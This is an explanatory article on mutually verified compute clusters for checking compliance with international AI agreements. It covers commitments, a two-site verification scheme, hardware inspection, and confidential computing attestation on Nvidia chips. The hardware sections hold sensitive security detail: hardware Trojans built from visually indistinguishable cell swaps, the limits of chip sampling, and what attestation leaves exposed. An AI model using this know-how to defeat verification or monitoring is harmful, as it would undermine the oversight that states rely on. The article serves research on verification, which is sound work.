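# Mutually verified compute clusters for AI development and verification

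## What a mutually verified cluster is and what problem it answers

A mutually verified compute cluster is a set of AI computers that parties who do not trust one another have all inspected and continue to monitor. The inspection covers the chips, the code and the building. Once each party is satisfied that the machines do only what everyone has agreed to, it can load secrets into them that it would not share with the others. Researchers have proposed such clusters mainly for checking compliance with international agreements on AI, and sometimes also for training and running AI models. There is no public record of a working one, although some of the components are already on the market.

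Suppose two rival states agree that nobody may train a large AI model on a listed set of dangerous biological data, or release one widely before testing how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses rules of both kinds. A company in the first state then trains a model for three months on several thousand chips and announces that it followed the rules. The second state will not take the company's word for it and wants to see the training data, the code and the finished weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. These are the company's most valuable property, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The second state also needs to keep its tests secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass.

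The developer is the company or state whose AI work is being examined. The technical literature calls it the Prover. The verifier checks the developer's claims, and could be a rival state, a regulator or an auditor. In an agreement between two AI powers, each state would be both developer and verifier.

### Why proof of compliance is also a leak

Arms control researchers call this difficulty the transparency-security tradeoff, because the information that would prove compliance would also weaken whoever discloses it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues that later designs build on, describes earlier cases of the problem. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. One of the main reasons the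 Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol is that effective checks would have given inspectors extensive access to the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets. For AI, *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, finds the tradeoff sharpest where even basic facts, such as the location or capacity of computers, could reveal strategic information.

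The tradeoff becomes more severe the more a check reveals beyond the fact in dispute. Harack and colleagues observe that a check revealing only whether a party complied would involve no tradeoff, and most proposals for mutually verified clusters are designed to come close to such a check.

An inspector who walks through a data center can see the building's layout, the inventory of machines and the cables between them, but not whether the chips are running a permitted job or a forbidden one, because they look identical either way. Such a visit is very unlikely to expose anything sensitive, which Harack and colleagues count as good for security, but it reveals too little for verification. Satellite images give the rough size of a site. Power readings are more informative, but Harack and colleagues report that nobody could yet use them to tell reliably what kind of work a data center was doing,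 even when the operator was not trying to hide it.

Someone or something has to examine a computer's data to learn what it computed. A person who does this will remember some of the data, but a machine's owner can erase its storage in a way that another party can check, which is called a memory wipe. The proposal is therefore to have a machine that both sides have vetted examine the data, and to wipe that machine afterwards.

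### Commitments, and who is deterred by them

A trustworthy examining machine solves only part of the problem, because the developer could give it the wrong data. In the case above, the company might submit a clean training set instead of the one it used. A cryptographic commitment guards against this swap. It is a short string that ties the developer to a specific piece of data without revealing that data.

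The string is usually the output of a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. The common hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. The output for "Hello" begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. No one knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string, or to recover an input from its string unless the input can be guessed.

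The company can therefore hash its training data in March and give the verifier only the 64-character hash. In September it opens the data inside a cluster that both sides trust, and the cluster computes the hash again. Changing even one character of the data would produce a different hash, so a match shows that these are the March data. If the data are guessable, such as a number between one and a thousand, the verifier could hash every candidate and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company attaches a long random string to the data before hashing. For very high stakes, Harack and colleagues suggest committing with several hash functions in parallel, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them.

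A matching hash shows that the data have not changed since the developer committed to them, but not that the chips ever processed those data. A company can hash a fake training set in March and present the same fake set in September, and the hashes will match. To rule this out, either the commitments must come from equipment at the developer's site that the verifier has also inspected, or someone must replay the declared work, which means running it again and checking whether it gives the recorded output.

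Commitments also limit how much the developer has to open. It can commit to every record of its work and let the verifier choose a few to open afterwards. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random picks will include at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 picks give a 96 percent chance of detection, however many records there are. This assumes that the verifier recognizes every false record it opens, which is hard to guarantee with AI workloads.

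How high the chance of detection needs to be depends on the cheat. Harack and colleagues plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that follows the rules only to the extent that it might get caught breaking them. Put as an inequality, with *q* for the chance of getting caught, *C* for the cost of getting caught and *G* for the gain from cheating, this party stays honest when

*q* × *C* > *G*.

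Deterring cheating can take far fewer checks than detecting it with near-certainty. Suppose that cheating brings a gain of 10 and getting caught brings a loss of 100. Any chance of detection above 10 percent is then enough to deter it. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 106 records at random provides that chance, which is about a thirtieth of the number needed for a 96 percent chance.

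The inequality also implies that deterrence can fail even when detection is certain (*q* = 1), because a state that expects a secret lead in AI to be decisive may value the gain above any penalty that others could impose. A cluster can only raise *q*, so the penalty has to come from sanctions or other state action.

### The two-site scheme

Harack and colleagues combine these pieces in what they call a neutral mutually verified data center. They define it as a data center that the parties to an agreement jointly build, maintain and secure for highly sensitive computations, "with neither party having access to the data". Elsewhere they add that a neutral institution, such as a third state or an international body, controls it while the developer and verifier both monitor it. In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Baker and colleagues describe a similar idea, "trusted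 clusters", which let a great deal of information in and very little out. In their version, the verifier provides and operates the machines while the developer controls what leaves the room, so the term does not imply a neutral owner.

Ideally, the owner of a data center could keep its computations secret from everyone and still prove, when and where the owner chooses, exactly and completely what they were. Harack and colleagues know of no system that achieves this. They propose to approximate it with two linked sites, in the following steps.

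1. Developer and verifier inspect two data centers. One is on the developer's territory and remains under its control, and the other is on neutral ground. Each has a digital perimeter, a boundary that data should not cross unnoticed.
2. The developer trains or runs its model at its own site. Equipment there produces commitments to the code, the inputs and the outputs. The chips can do this themselves through attestation, a signed statement by a chip about which hardware it is and which code it is running. Alternatively, devices in the network can hash the traffic that passes between machines. The verifier receives the commitments, and the data stay where they are.
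3. Later the developer sends the data, encrypted, to the neutral site, and the verifier sends its secret tests. Each side can first check the neutral machines' attestation for itself, a step that *Double Blind Evals* (2026) requires of every participant before any data move.
4. The neutral site hashes the developer's data and compares the result with the earlier commitments. If they match, it runs the tests on the data.
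5. Only the verdict leaves, in a format that the parties agreed on beforehand and that is often a single yes or no. Both sides see it, and the neutral site then erases the data in a way that both can check.

In the opening case, a program at the neutral site would search the company's real training set for the listed biological data, and the second state's tests would run against the real weights. The second state would learn whether the company had complied. It would not obtain the weights, and the company would not see the test questions.

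The scheme appeals to its designers for two reasons. The developer keeps its hardware and data at its own site, so no central body accumulates control over everyone's computing. The tests also work on the actual data, whereas a verifier outside the site would have to guess from heat or power draw. Only the neutral site strictly needs chips with built-in confidential computing, meaning hardware that isolates data during processing and attests to the code that processes it. At the developer's site, network devices could produce the commitments, so older chips could be used there. Cankaya and colleagues have since worked out a design along these lines, in which the verifier receives only hashes of the traffic in and out of the developer's data center and a separate secure facility opens the records that the verifier challenges.

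The scheme also has drawbacks. The developer has to let a rival inspect a working data center and leave monitoring equipment in it. Every rule has to be expressed as a computation on digital files. Harack and colleagues also concede that the scheme cannot, on its own, verify work that relies on outside tools such as the internet, because data can enter and leave through those tools. This is a serious limitation because models now routinely browse the web and call other services during tasks.

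### Three ways to use such a cluster

The two-site scheme falls between a more modest scheme and a more ambitious one. The three differ in how much of the developer's activity a verdict can cover and how much the developer must expose or give up in return.

The modest version is a cluster used only for audits. The developer's own data center stays closed, and the developer brings its declared work to the cluster for testing and partial replay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such a check in a "mutually trusted data center", which would ideally report only whether the declaration is correct. According to the paper, the major downside is that replay needs access to the developer's code, which is among the most sensitive things an AI company owns. An audit cluster can be small, because spot checks take only a fraction of the computing power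 of the original work, and it intrudes least on the developer's daily business. However, it can check only the work that the developer declares. A successful replay is good evidence that the declared training run took place, but it provides no evidence about what the developer's chips did for the rest of the year.

Joining the developer's site to a neutral one narrows that gap. The commitments cover everything that passes through the monitored equipment, including work the developer would prefer not to disclose, and the verifier can ask for an explanation of any of it. But this requires inspecting a large facility in constant use. AI chips fail often, and each repair is a chance to tamper unless an inspector watches.

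In the ambitious version, the developer trains and runs its models inside a neutral data center, and the audits run on neighboring machines so that the data never have to leave the building for checking. The developer therefore does its everyday work in a building it does not control alone, and it risks losing the computers it works on if the agreement collapses.

### What no cluster can settle

All of these arrangements deal with known computers. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four parts. An audit cluster can help with the first two, establishing that declared work is described accurately and that it complies with the rules. Commitments from the developer's site help with the third, showing that known data centers did no undeclared work. A cluster doesn't help with the fourth, showing that there are no hidden data centers, and Cankaya and colleagues place hidden computing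 power outside the scope of their design. States would have to look for it by other means, such as chip tracking from the factory onwards, satellite images, whistleblowers and espionage.

This matters because a rational cheat would choose whichever of the four parts is easiest to evade. According to Baker and colleagues, the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there. An excellent cluster would then mostly shift cheating to undeclared chips. Counting chips is a partial remedy because they are physical and finite, so the more of the known supply a state can account for, the less is left for secret use. But the count is only as reliable as the estimate of the supply, and a state might also make chips in secret. Harack and colleagues imagine flawless verification of 80 percent of a developer's hardware and ask how worried the verifier should be about the other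 20 percent. They find no general answer, because it depends on what the agreement is for. Small projects may also go undetected, since the methods that Baker and colleagues assess are meant for work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, and anything much smaller may fall within the margin of error.

The other limit is that the rules a cluster can check may not prevent the harm the parties had in mind, which Baker and colleagues treat as an open problem. Such a rule might cap the number of operations used to train a model, or the model's score on a test. The company in the opening case might train its model without any of the listed data, and the model might still learn much of the same biology from papers that nobody thought to list. If the tests then missed this knowledge, the cluster would correctly confirm that the model followed the rules, even though the model was dangerous.

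## How rival parties check the hardware and the building

The two-site scheme works only if the machines match their owner's declarations. A rigged network device can produce commitments to traffic that never existed, and an attestation is worthless if someone has altered the chip that signs it. Both parties therefore have to inspect the building, its cables and the chips in its racks before either loads a secret. Most of this work resembles ordinary arms control inspection and looks feasible, except for the chips, and researchers disagree about what to do about them.

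### From the drawings to the finished hall

Engineers from each side first review the design. They check the floor plan, the list of approved equipment, the wiring diagrams and the software that starts each machine for anything that could carry data out or switch off a monitor. The developer has particular reason to fear that the monitoring devices will spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same published design for these devices and keep it as simple as possible. Harack and colleagues also propose paying outsiders to find flaws in it, because even two great powers working together might miss something. The rewards would have to be large by current standards. According to Baker and colleagues, companies rarely offer more than $100,000, even for the discovery of a critical hardware flaw.

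Inspectors also watch the construction, because a sound design doesn't help if the builders install something else. They can spot a transmitter inside a wall much more easily while the wall is still open. The developer has to show that no device in the building can send a signal except through the monitored cables, and that nobody can bring one in later. Harack and colleagues point out that this gets harder as components shrink, and that small drones are another way to smuggle them in.

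Inspectors next count the chips, check each one against a register of unique identifiers, and trace the cables, because the wiring determines which machines can exchange data. The identifier can be a secret key inside the chip, but if inspectors update the register only on rare visits, adhesive glitter and a photograph could be enough. The flecks settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so a later photograph would reveal a substituted chip.

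*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds a cross-check for undeclared chips. Inspectors calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare it with the actual supply. In a hall of 100,000 chips, 10,000 extra would raise the load by roughly a tenth, but the load from ten extra would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

### Watching for tampering without watching the work

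After the inspectors leave, the hall has to stay as they found it. Ordinary and infrared cameras, acoustic sensors, radar and accelerometers can all detect someone opening a cabinet without recording what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues think most such measures would have no effect on the developer's security, so the developer could accept many of them. The most detailed alternative to their approach is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. In this design, the verifier's sensors monitor for suspicious radio and acoustic signals and can send the verifier only an alarm.

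The sensors also need checking, since a camera could contain a hidden transmitter and a very fast power meter could pick up traces of the data. A tamper-evident seal is meant to show that someone has opened a device, and a tamper-resistant case is meant to make opening it slow and expensive. Harack and colleagues consider both very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend years on the problem. Cankaya therefore treats seals as an extra layer and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the hardware for as long as it is in use.

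Inspectors also make random return visits, so the developer cannot know which rack they will open next. In a challenge inspection, the verifier names a place it wants to see. A state could abuse this right to enter rooms unrelated to the agreement, so the parties have to define its scope carefully. Nuclear inspections offer some models. The host's representatives accompany the inspectors everywhere, and the parties can agree to shroud an object, or to weigh it and measure it from outside. Such rules take a lot of negotiation. The verification protocol of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, for example, is about 500 pages long.

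There would be too much hardware for inspectors to examine all of it often. Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. Harack and colleagues conclude that a full inspection makes sense once, at the start, and that later visits should cover only small portions of the hardware.

### The daily problem of failed chips

If 1 percent of the chips in a hall of 100,000 failed each year, technicians would replace nearly three a day, and at 5 percent they would replace about 14. Each time, they would have to open a sealed rack and install a chip that was not there during the original inspection.

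Hardware failures also make tampering harder to recognize. The verifier can have each machine answer a coded signal every few seconds, so that nobody could remove and modify one unnoticed. But a dead chip also stops answering, and Harack and colleagues warn that lost contact is not reliable evidence of tampering. Treating every lost signal as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but ignoring lost signals would give the developer a routine excuse for opening racks.

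The parties could keep a sealed stock of spares on site that both sides examined along with the original chips. When a chip fails, the developer asks for a replacement, the parties draw a spare at random, and an inspector watches the exchange and updates the register. The verifier may want to take the failed chip to a laboratory to find out why it failed, but the developer will not want it to leave the site if it might still hold some of the developer's data.

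### Why advanced chips are the weak point

Seals, cameras and registers can show that the chip in a given slot is the one the technicians installed, but not what is inside it. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits a hardware Trojan. It might sign false attestations, switch off a security check or leak data. A software update cannot remove it, and it can stay inactive until triggered.

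One person could make such a change without the whole factory conspiring. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) points out that companies usually send their finished designs to an outside manufacturer. Someone with access to the files in transit could replace a few circuit elements, and the factory would then produce the altered chip by its normal process.

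The standard way to inspect a chip is to strip it layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Analysts compare the images with the layout that the designer declared, then check that layout against the declared circuit. If they don't trust the designer either, they must also search the circuit itself for backdoors. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. The inspection destroys the chip, and Harack and colleagues know of no technique that can image such an advanced chip without destroying it. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for one chip does not show that another from the same batch is clean.

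Some less destructive methods exist, but none is sufficient yet. X-rays can in principle image a chip's wiring and leave the chip intact. Dorschel and colleagues report that the available techniques either need a synchrotron (a type of particle accelerator) or cannot resolve fine enough detail. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists several X-ray methods and quotes an assessment that this research is still at an early stage. Electrical tests are quicker than imaging and can leave the chip usable. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), this makes them attractive for screening large numbers of parts. However, a Trojan that does nothing until triggered is hard to find by testing how the chip behaves.

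Even the destructive method can miss an alteration. Chip designers assemble circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that perform simple logical operations. Dorschel and colleagues took a public collection of microscope images of four chips, with nominal feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers, and compared cells of equal width that perform different operations. On every chip they found pairs that were impossible or nearly impossible to tell apart, and the problem was markedly worse on the 28-nanometer chip. Most of the pairs were logical opposites. For example, one cell outputs a 1 when its two inputs differ, and the other outputs a 0. The researchers then swapped such cells in the design of a small open-source processor to build a backdoor that gave an attacker privileges they should not have had.

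These results apply to one set of images. More sensitive microscopy might separate some of the pairs, although using it across a whole chip would be expensive. Current AI chips have much finer features than any of the four chips studied, so the trend is a reason for concern but does not measure the risk in current chips. Once engineers know which cells look alike, they can leave them out of future designs, which Dorschel and colleagues expect would make chips only slightly larger and slower.

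### What sampling can and cannot catch

Since a thorough inspection destroys the chip, the parties can inspect only a sample. They can use cut-and-choose, a cryptographic procedure that *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* recommends for destructive imaging. The supplier delivers more chips than the cluster needs. The inspectors take apart a random selection, and the cluster uses the rest. A supplier that has altered some chips cannot know whether the inspectors will pick them.

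Suppose a delivery contains 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are altered. The formula for checking records at random also applies to chips, so inspecting 300 chosen at random finds at least one altered chip with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only one chip is altered, the chance of finding it is 300 in 100,000, or 0.3 percent.

| Altered chips among 100,000 | Chance of finding one after inspecting 300 | Chance after inspecting 3,000 |
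|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 26% | 95% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |

Destroying 300 chips costs $9 million at $30,000 per chip, the price that Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100. That is a small price for protection against large-scale cheating. To hide a forbidden training run from monitors built into its chips, a developer would have to rig most of the chips used in it, possibly thousands.

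Stealing data may take only one modified part. AI chips work in tightly connected groups that exchange large amounts of data, often unencrypted, and Harack and colleagues give the example of a part inside such a group that could reach all of it. They consider it infeasible to guard against this threat by inspecting finished chips. To find a single modified part with 95 percent probability, the inspectors would have to destroy 95,000 of the 100,000 chips. Deterrence doesn't help much either, because with a 0.3 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be more than 300 times the gain to deter theft.

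Destroying chips to inspect them is much more practical for a small cluster that only performs audits. Suppose the cluster needs 64 chips, and the parties buy 1,280 and destroy all but 64, chosen at random. A single implant then has only a 5 percent chance of ending up in the cluster, and the destroyed chips cost about $36 million, which a major power could easily afford. Imaging those 1,216 chips would be harder. Baker and colleagues propose to speed it up by stripping different copies down to different layers at the same time, or by scanning only the security-critical part of each chip. The second option would save the most work, but an implant could then go undetected in the rest of the chip.

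All these figures assume that the inspectors recognize every altered chip they open. If they recognized only half, the 95 percent in the first example would fall to 78 percent. If the alteration consisted only of swaps that the microscope cannot show, the inspectors would miss it even if they destroyed every chip.

### Building chips together, or building simpler ones

One remedy is for representatives of both parties to observe a chip's design and every stage of its production, so that nobody has to reconstruct its history from microscope images afterward. Harack and colleagues see a large benefit in this, because the parties could then build verification features into the fastest hardware. But the leading designers and manufacturers, such as Nvidia and Taiwan's TSMC, owe part of their lead to trade secrets that foreign observers might learn. Their home governments would regard such leaks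 as an economic risk and perhaps a military one. No one has yet worked out how to supervise the production of an advanced chip without revealing these secrets. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips. Disclosure may therefore do less harm than it seems, though this argument is unlikely to persuade the companies.

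Joint production also doesn't help with the chips already in use. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Designing and manufacturing a new chip would also take years.

The other remedy is to use chips that inspectors can check after manufacture. Analysts can already reliably image single-layer chips with large features. These chips are far slower than current ones, and Harack and colleagues expect the loss of speed to be worst for AI processors and the network equipment that connects them, because these have improved the most in recent years. A cluster made only of easily inspected chips could not train or test a leading model quickly enough to be useful.

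A compromise is to keep the fast chips but not rely on them, and to surround them with simple, inspectable devices. A device that hashes traffic on a cable does much less than the processors at either end, but it still has to hash data as fast as the cable carries it. Harack and colleagues leave open whether rival states could trust any existing network equipment that is fast enough.

If no remedy is ready in time, the parties can switch the machines off. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires this wherever available checks cannot give enough assurance that AI hardware is not doing prohibited work. Inspectors or other approved methods would then confirm that the hardware stays off, which is much easier than finding out what a running chip is doing.

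### What nuclear inspectors learned about equipment

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, shows that rivals can agree on inspection equipment. American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory could X-ray containers large enough to hold a banned missile, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Harack and colleagues attribute the treaty's success to such equipment, which engineers had begun to develop years before the signing. But the X-ray machine only had to tell one type of missile from another, and missiles are many meters long, which is easier than finding a change a few nanometers across in a chip.

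Nuclear warheads are a closer parallel, because the measurement is secret. A warhead's radiation shows whether it is genuine, but also how it is built. Since around 1990, engineers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation and shows only a pass or a fail. The host must be sure the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure the host has not rigged it. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University says in *Vintage Apple computer system* (Princeton Engineering, 2019) that a host who builds the device and controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

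In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that nearly thirty years of work had produced several prototypes but none that met both requirements. Most contained complex electronics that neither side could fully check, and some ran commercial operating systems such as Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser instead built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped its complete circuit from photographs.

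They give two reasons for trusting such an old chip. It has so little computing power that hiding a malicious function in it would be extremely difficult. It also seems implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat a type of inspection that nobody had yet designed.

Their device records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into twelve groups. It then compares the count in each group, *M*, with the count *T* from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, by adding up

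(*M* − *T*)² / *T*

over the twelve groups. A low total means a match. In the test, a cobalt source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium added stood in for a fake. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the totals for the two were clearly different.

The experiment shows that a very simple computer can do this job, but not that two governments would accept the result, since no one has tried the device on a real warhead. The add-on cards that connect the detector to the computer also contain newer parts. A manufacturer still makes the 6502, so inspectors would need to confirm that a particular chip is old or unmodified. Kütt and Glaser suggest checking it with high-resolution X-rays. This is more realistic for the 6502 than for an AI chip because the 6502's features are 8 micrometers wide, nearly 300 times the size of those on the 28-nanometer chip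 that Dorschel and colleagues studied.

An AI chip has millions of times as many transistors as a 6502, and no chip from the 1970s could run a modern model. But a cluster could still use these older chips for small jobs that both sides have to trust, such as checking whether two hashes match.

### Shared machines or duplicate machines

Harack and colleagues respond to this history by calling for more work on hardware that both sides can verify. Cankaya draws the opposite conclusion and urges researchers to give very low priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. The working paper proposes that each side rely only on chips it made itself, and that the machines check one another.

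1. At least three small clusters stand in an isolated room inside the developer's data center. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They use different hardware and software.
2. Optical splitters send a copy of every input to each cluster.
3. Each cluster runs the audit on its own.
4. The clusters compare their verdicts. Nothing leaves the room unless the verdicts agree, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

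Both parties still have to inspect the building and the few parts they share, but those parts contain no computer chips. An optical splitter can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If the parties doubt a splitter, they can remove it and send it to a laboratory.

Duplication is a good defense against false results. To get a false verdict of compliance past the verifier, the developer would have to subvert the machine that the verifier built. In a cluster of shared machines, one undetected Trojan in the right place might be enough. But the protection depends on the machines failing independently. If an attacker had a 1 in 10 chance of subverting each of three unrelated machines, the chance of subverting all of them would be 1 in 1,000. If all three contained the same flawed chip, the chance would be 1 in 10.

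That is a practical concern because few companies make fast AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the best ones. Many states have no suitable chip of their own. Cankaya proposes having a small, trusted device supervise a fast, untrusted chip. The trusted device gives the chip a computation that the developer claims to have done, but withholds the claimed result so that a compromised chip cannot simply copy it. The trusted device then compares the two results. The untrusted chip could still be rigged to return a wrong answer. The mismatch would block the verdict, which may leak one bit of information, and the parties would have to work out whether the cause was an attack or a fault. Cankaya suggests that they agree in advance how many mismatches to tolerate before investigating.

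Little experimental evidence supports the whole arrangement. Cankaya cites earlier work in which a small trusted unit supervised many untrusted processors in case some contained Trojans. But that work's prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip, so it did not test whether hardware from different suppliers would fail independently.

Duplication protects secrecy much less. The verifier's machine has to read the developer's weights and training data to audit them, and comparing verdicts cannot show whether that machine has also kept a copy or is trying to transmit one. The developer is handing its secrets to a machine that its rival designed and built, whereas an attacker targeting shared hardware would first have to get an implant past the joint checks. Cankaya accepts this and relies on the isolated room to keep the data in, while conceding that there is practically no tolerance for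 leaks to the verifier and that even a few bits could matter. But the audit room might hold as few as three racks, which the parties could guard far more strictly than a whole data center.

The problem is less severe for the network devices that produce commitments. The verifier's device receives the developer's traffic, but it is only permitted to output a series of hashes. The developer can compute the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and would notice any extra or altered character. In case no single network device satisfies both sides, Harack and colleagues similarly suggest using two or more independently designed systems that make the same commitments, perhaps with another from a credible third party. Only the developer's system would keep the readable data.

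The two approaches are therefore closer than Cankaya's criticism suggests, and the better choice depends on which failure the parties fear more. Duplicate machines better protect the correctness of a verdict as long as nobody can verify an advanced chip. Shared machines would better protect the developer's secrets if the parties could trust them, but sampling cannot rule out a single implant in a large cluster. Either way, the developer has to assume that some chip near its data may be rigged to leak it, and that the walls and cables around that chip must stop anything it sends.

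## Confidential computing and tamper-resistant enclosures

Confidential computing, which the two-site scheme relies on at its neutral site, partly protects data on someone else's computer. Cloud customers cannot inspect the machines they rent, and an administrator of an ordinary server can read whatever is in its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by isolating the program and its data in a trusted execution environment. Chip makers already sell this protection, but they designed it mainly against dishonest administrators and hackers, and a rival state that can take the machines apart is a much stronger adversary.

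### How a chip proves what it is running

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how attestation works on Nvidia's H100, part of the company's Hopper generation. Nvidia has published few details, so they combined its patents and open-source driver code with experiments on a real chip.

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip, where only a built-in security processor can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
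2. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it checks and loads the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip's components. The chip then combines its factory secret with hashes of some of that firmware to derive an attestation key. Different firmware would give a different key.
3. A party that wants proof requests a report and includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old one. The report holds 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, and the chip signs it with the attestation key.
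4. The party checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates up to Nvidia's own. It asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has lost its validity, and compares the hashes with a list of correct values that Nvidia publishes.
5. If everything matches, the party releases the key that decrypts its data. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a program that does this automatically and sends the key straight into the protected memory. Until then, the machine holds only encrypted files.

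The H100's report covers the chip's firmware and settings, but not the program it is about to run. That program starts on the server's central processor, and Nvidia's system requires a processor that also supports confidential computing, such as recent ones from Intel and AMD. The central processor hashes the software as it loads and signs its own report. Each party therefore has to check both reports, and a weakness in the central processor also undermines the AI chip's protection.

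Suppose the company from the opening case brings its training data to the neutral site, and the rival state brings its list of forbidden biological data. Both sides have read the search program's source code, compiled it and written down the hash of the resulting file. At the site, each side requests fresh reports, checks that they contain the same hash and releases its decryption key. Each side learns which chips are in use, which firmware they run and that the agreed program has started. Each side's data stays hidden from the other side and from the site's operator.

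The hashes will match only if the same source code always compiles to exactly the same file. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an assessment from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives the author's own views, says this is not yet the norm. The company may also refuse to show its rival the source code of its training software, although both sides would need to read any part that the audit relies on.

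Some information also remains visible to whoever runs the machine. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the content of its commands but leaves most of their metadata readable, and that the duration of a transfer can hint at its size. They also probed about 4.2 million control addresses on the chip. With confidential computing switched on, 1,042 still returned values to the host, and no public documentation explains what those addresses are for.

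### What current AI chips protect, and at what cost

A leading model is too large for one chip, so the protection has to cover the links between chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 did not encrypt these links or the memory next to the processor, so groups of H100s had to exchange protected data by a slower route through the host. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links among up to eight chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Blackwell also encrypts the memory, but *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both generations control access to the memory and store its contents unencrypted. If *CloakLM* is right, someone who managed to probe the memory directly could read a model's weights.

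Nvidia states that its newest generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72 system, extends the protection to a full rack of 72 AI chips and 36 central processors, more than enough for a 64-chip audit cluster. Someone still has to check all these parts together. The program of the CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, lists a talk on the difficulty of attesting dozens of chips and network switches as one system.

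The most detailed published measurements of confidential computing's performance overhead are for Blackwell. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with and without confidential computing on a single server with eight B200 chips.

| Work on the B200 server | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Answering queries on one chip, adapted software | under 1% |
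| Answering queries on four chips, long answers | about 1.5% |
| Answering queries on eight chips, long answers | about 3% |
| Answering queries on eight chips, short answers | about 14% |
| Answering queries on one chip, standard software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight chips, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight chips, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The calculations themselves run at almost full speed. Some of the delay comes from the encrypted channel between the central processor and the AI chip, which adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. Software can avoid most of this by recording a long series of instructions and sending them as one. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the instructions were bundled.

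Encrypting the traffic between chips causes the other delay, which software can reduce but not remove. It affects training most, because chips constantly exchange intermediate results during training. Nvidia's test of the later B300 chip, in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, found 1 to 7.5 percent lower output when answering queries, which is broadly consistent with Asad and Grunseid's figures. Nvidia sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so both sets of figures come from businesses with an interest in the technology.

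An overhead of a few percent is no obstacle to running tests in an audit cluster. The figures are much less informative about training a leading model under protection, because such a run spreads over thousands of servers. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks the fast path for sending data directly between chips in different servers, but they did not measure the resulting slowdown. The mode also disables the detailed timing tools that engineers use to speed up their code, because those tools could leak protected data. Losing them would be a daily nuisance for a developer working inside a neutral data center.

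### What the protection assumes

With attestation, the parties no longer need to trust the machine's operator, but they have to trust the chip's maker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, users trust that AMD has kept its root keys secure, put no backdoor in the chip and written firmware without exploitable flaws. They also assume that nobody with specialized equipment gets physical access to the running machine.

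The signing keys matter most because every report depends on them. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can get a new key certified, can in principle produce a valid report for any code without having the chip. Because Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies, a Chinese inspector would have to believe that the US government has never obtained their keys or persuaded them to certify a false one.

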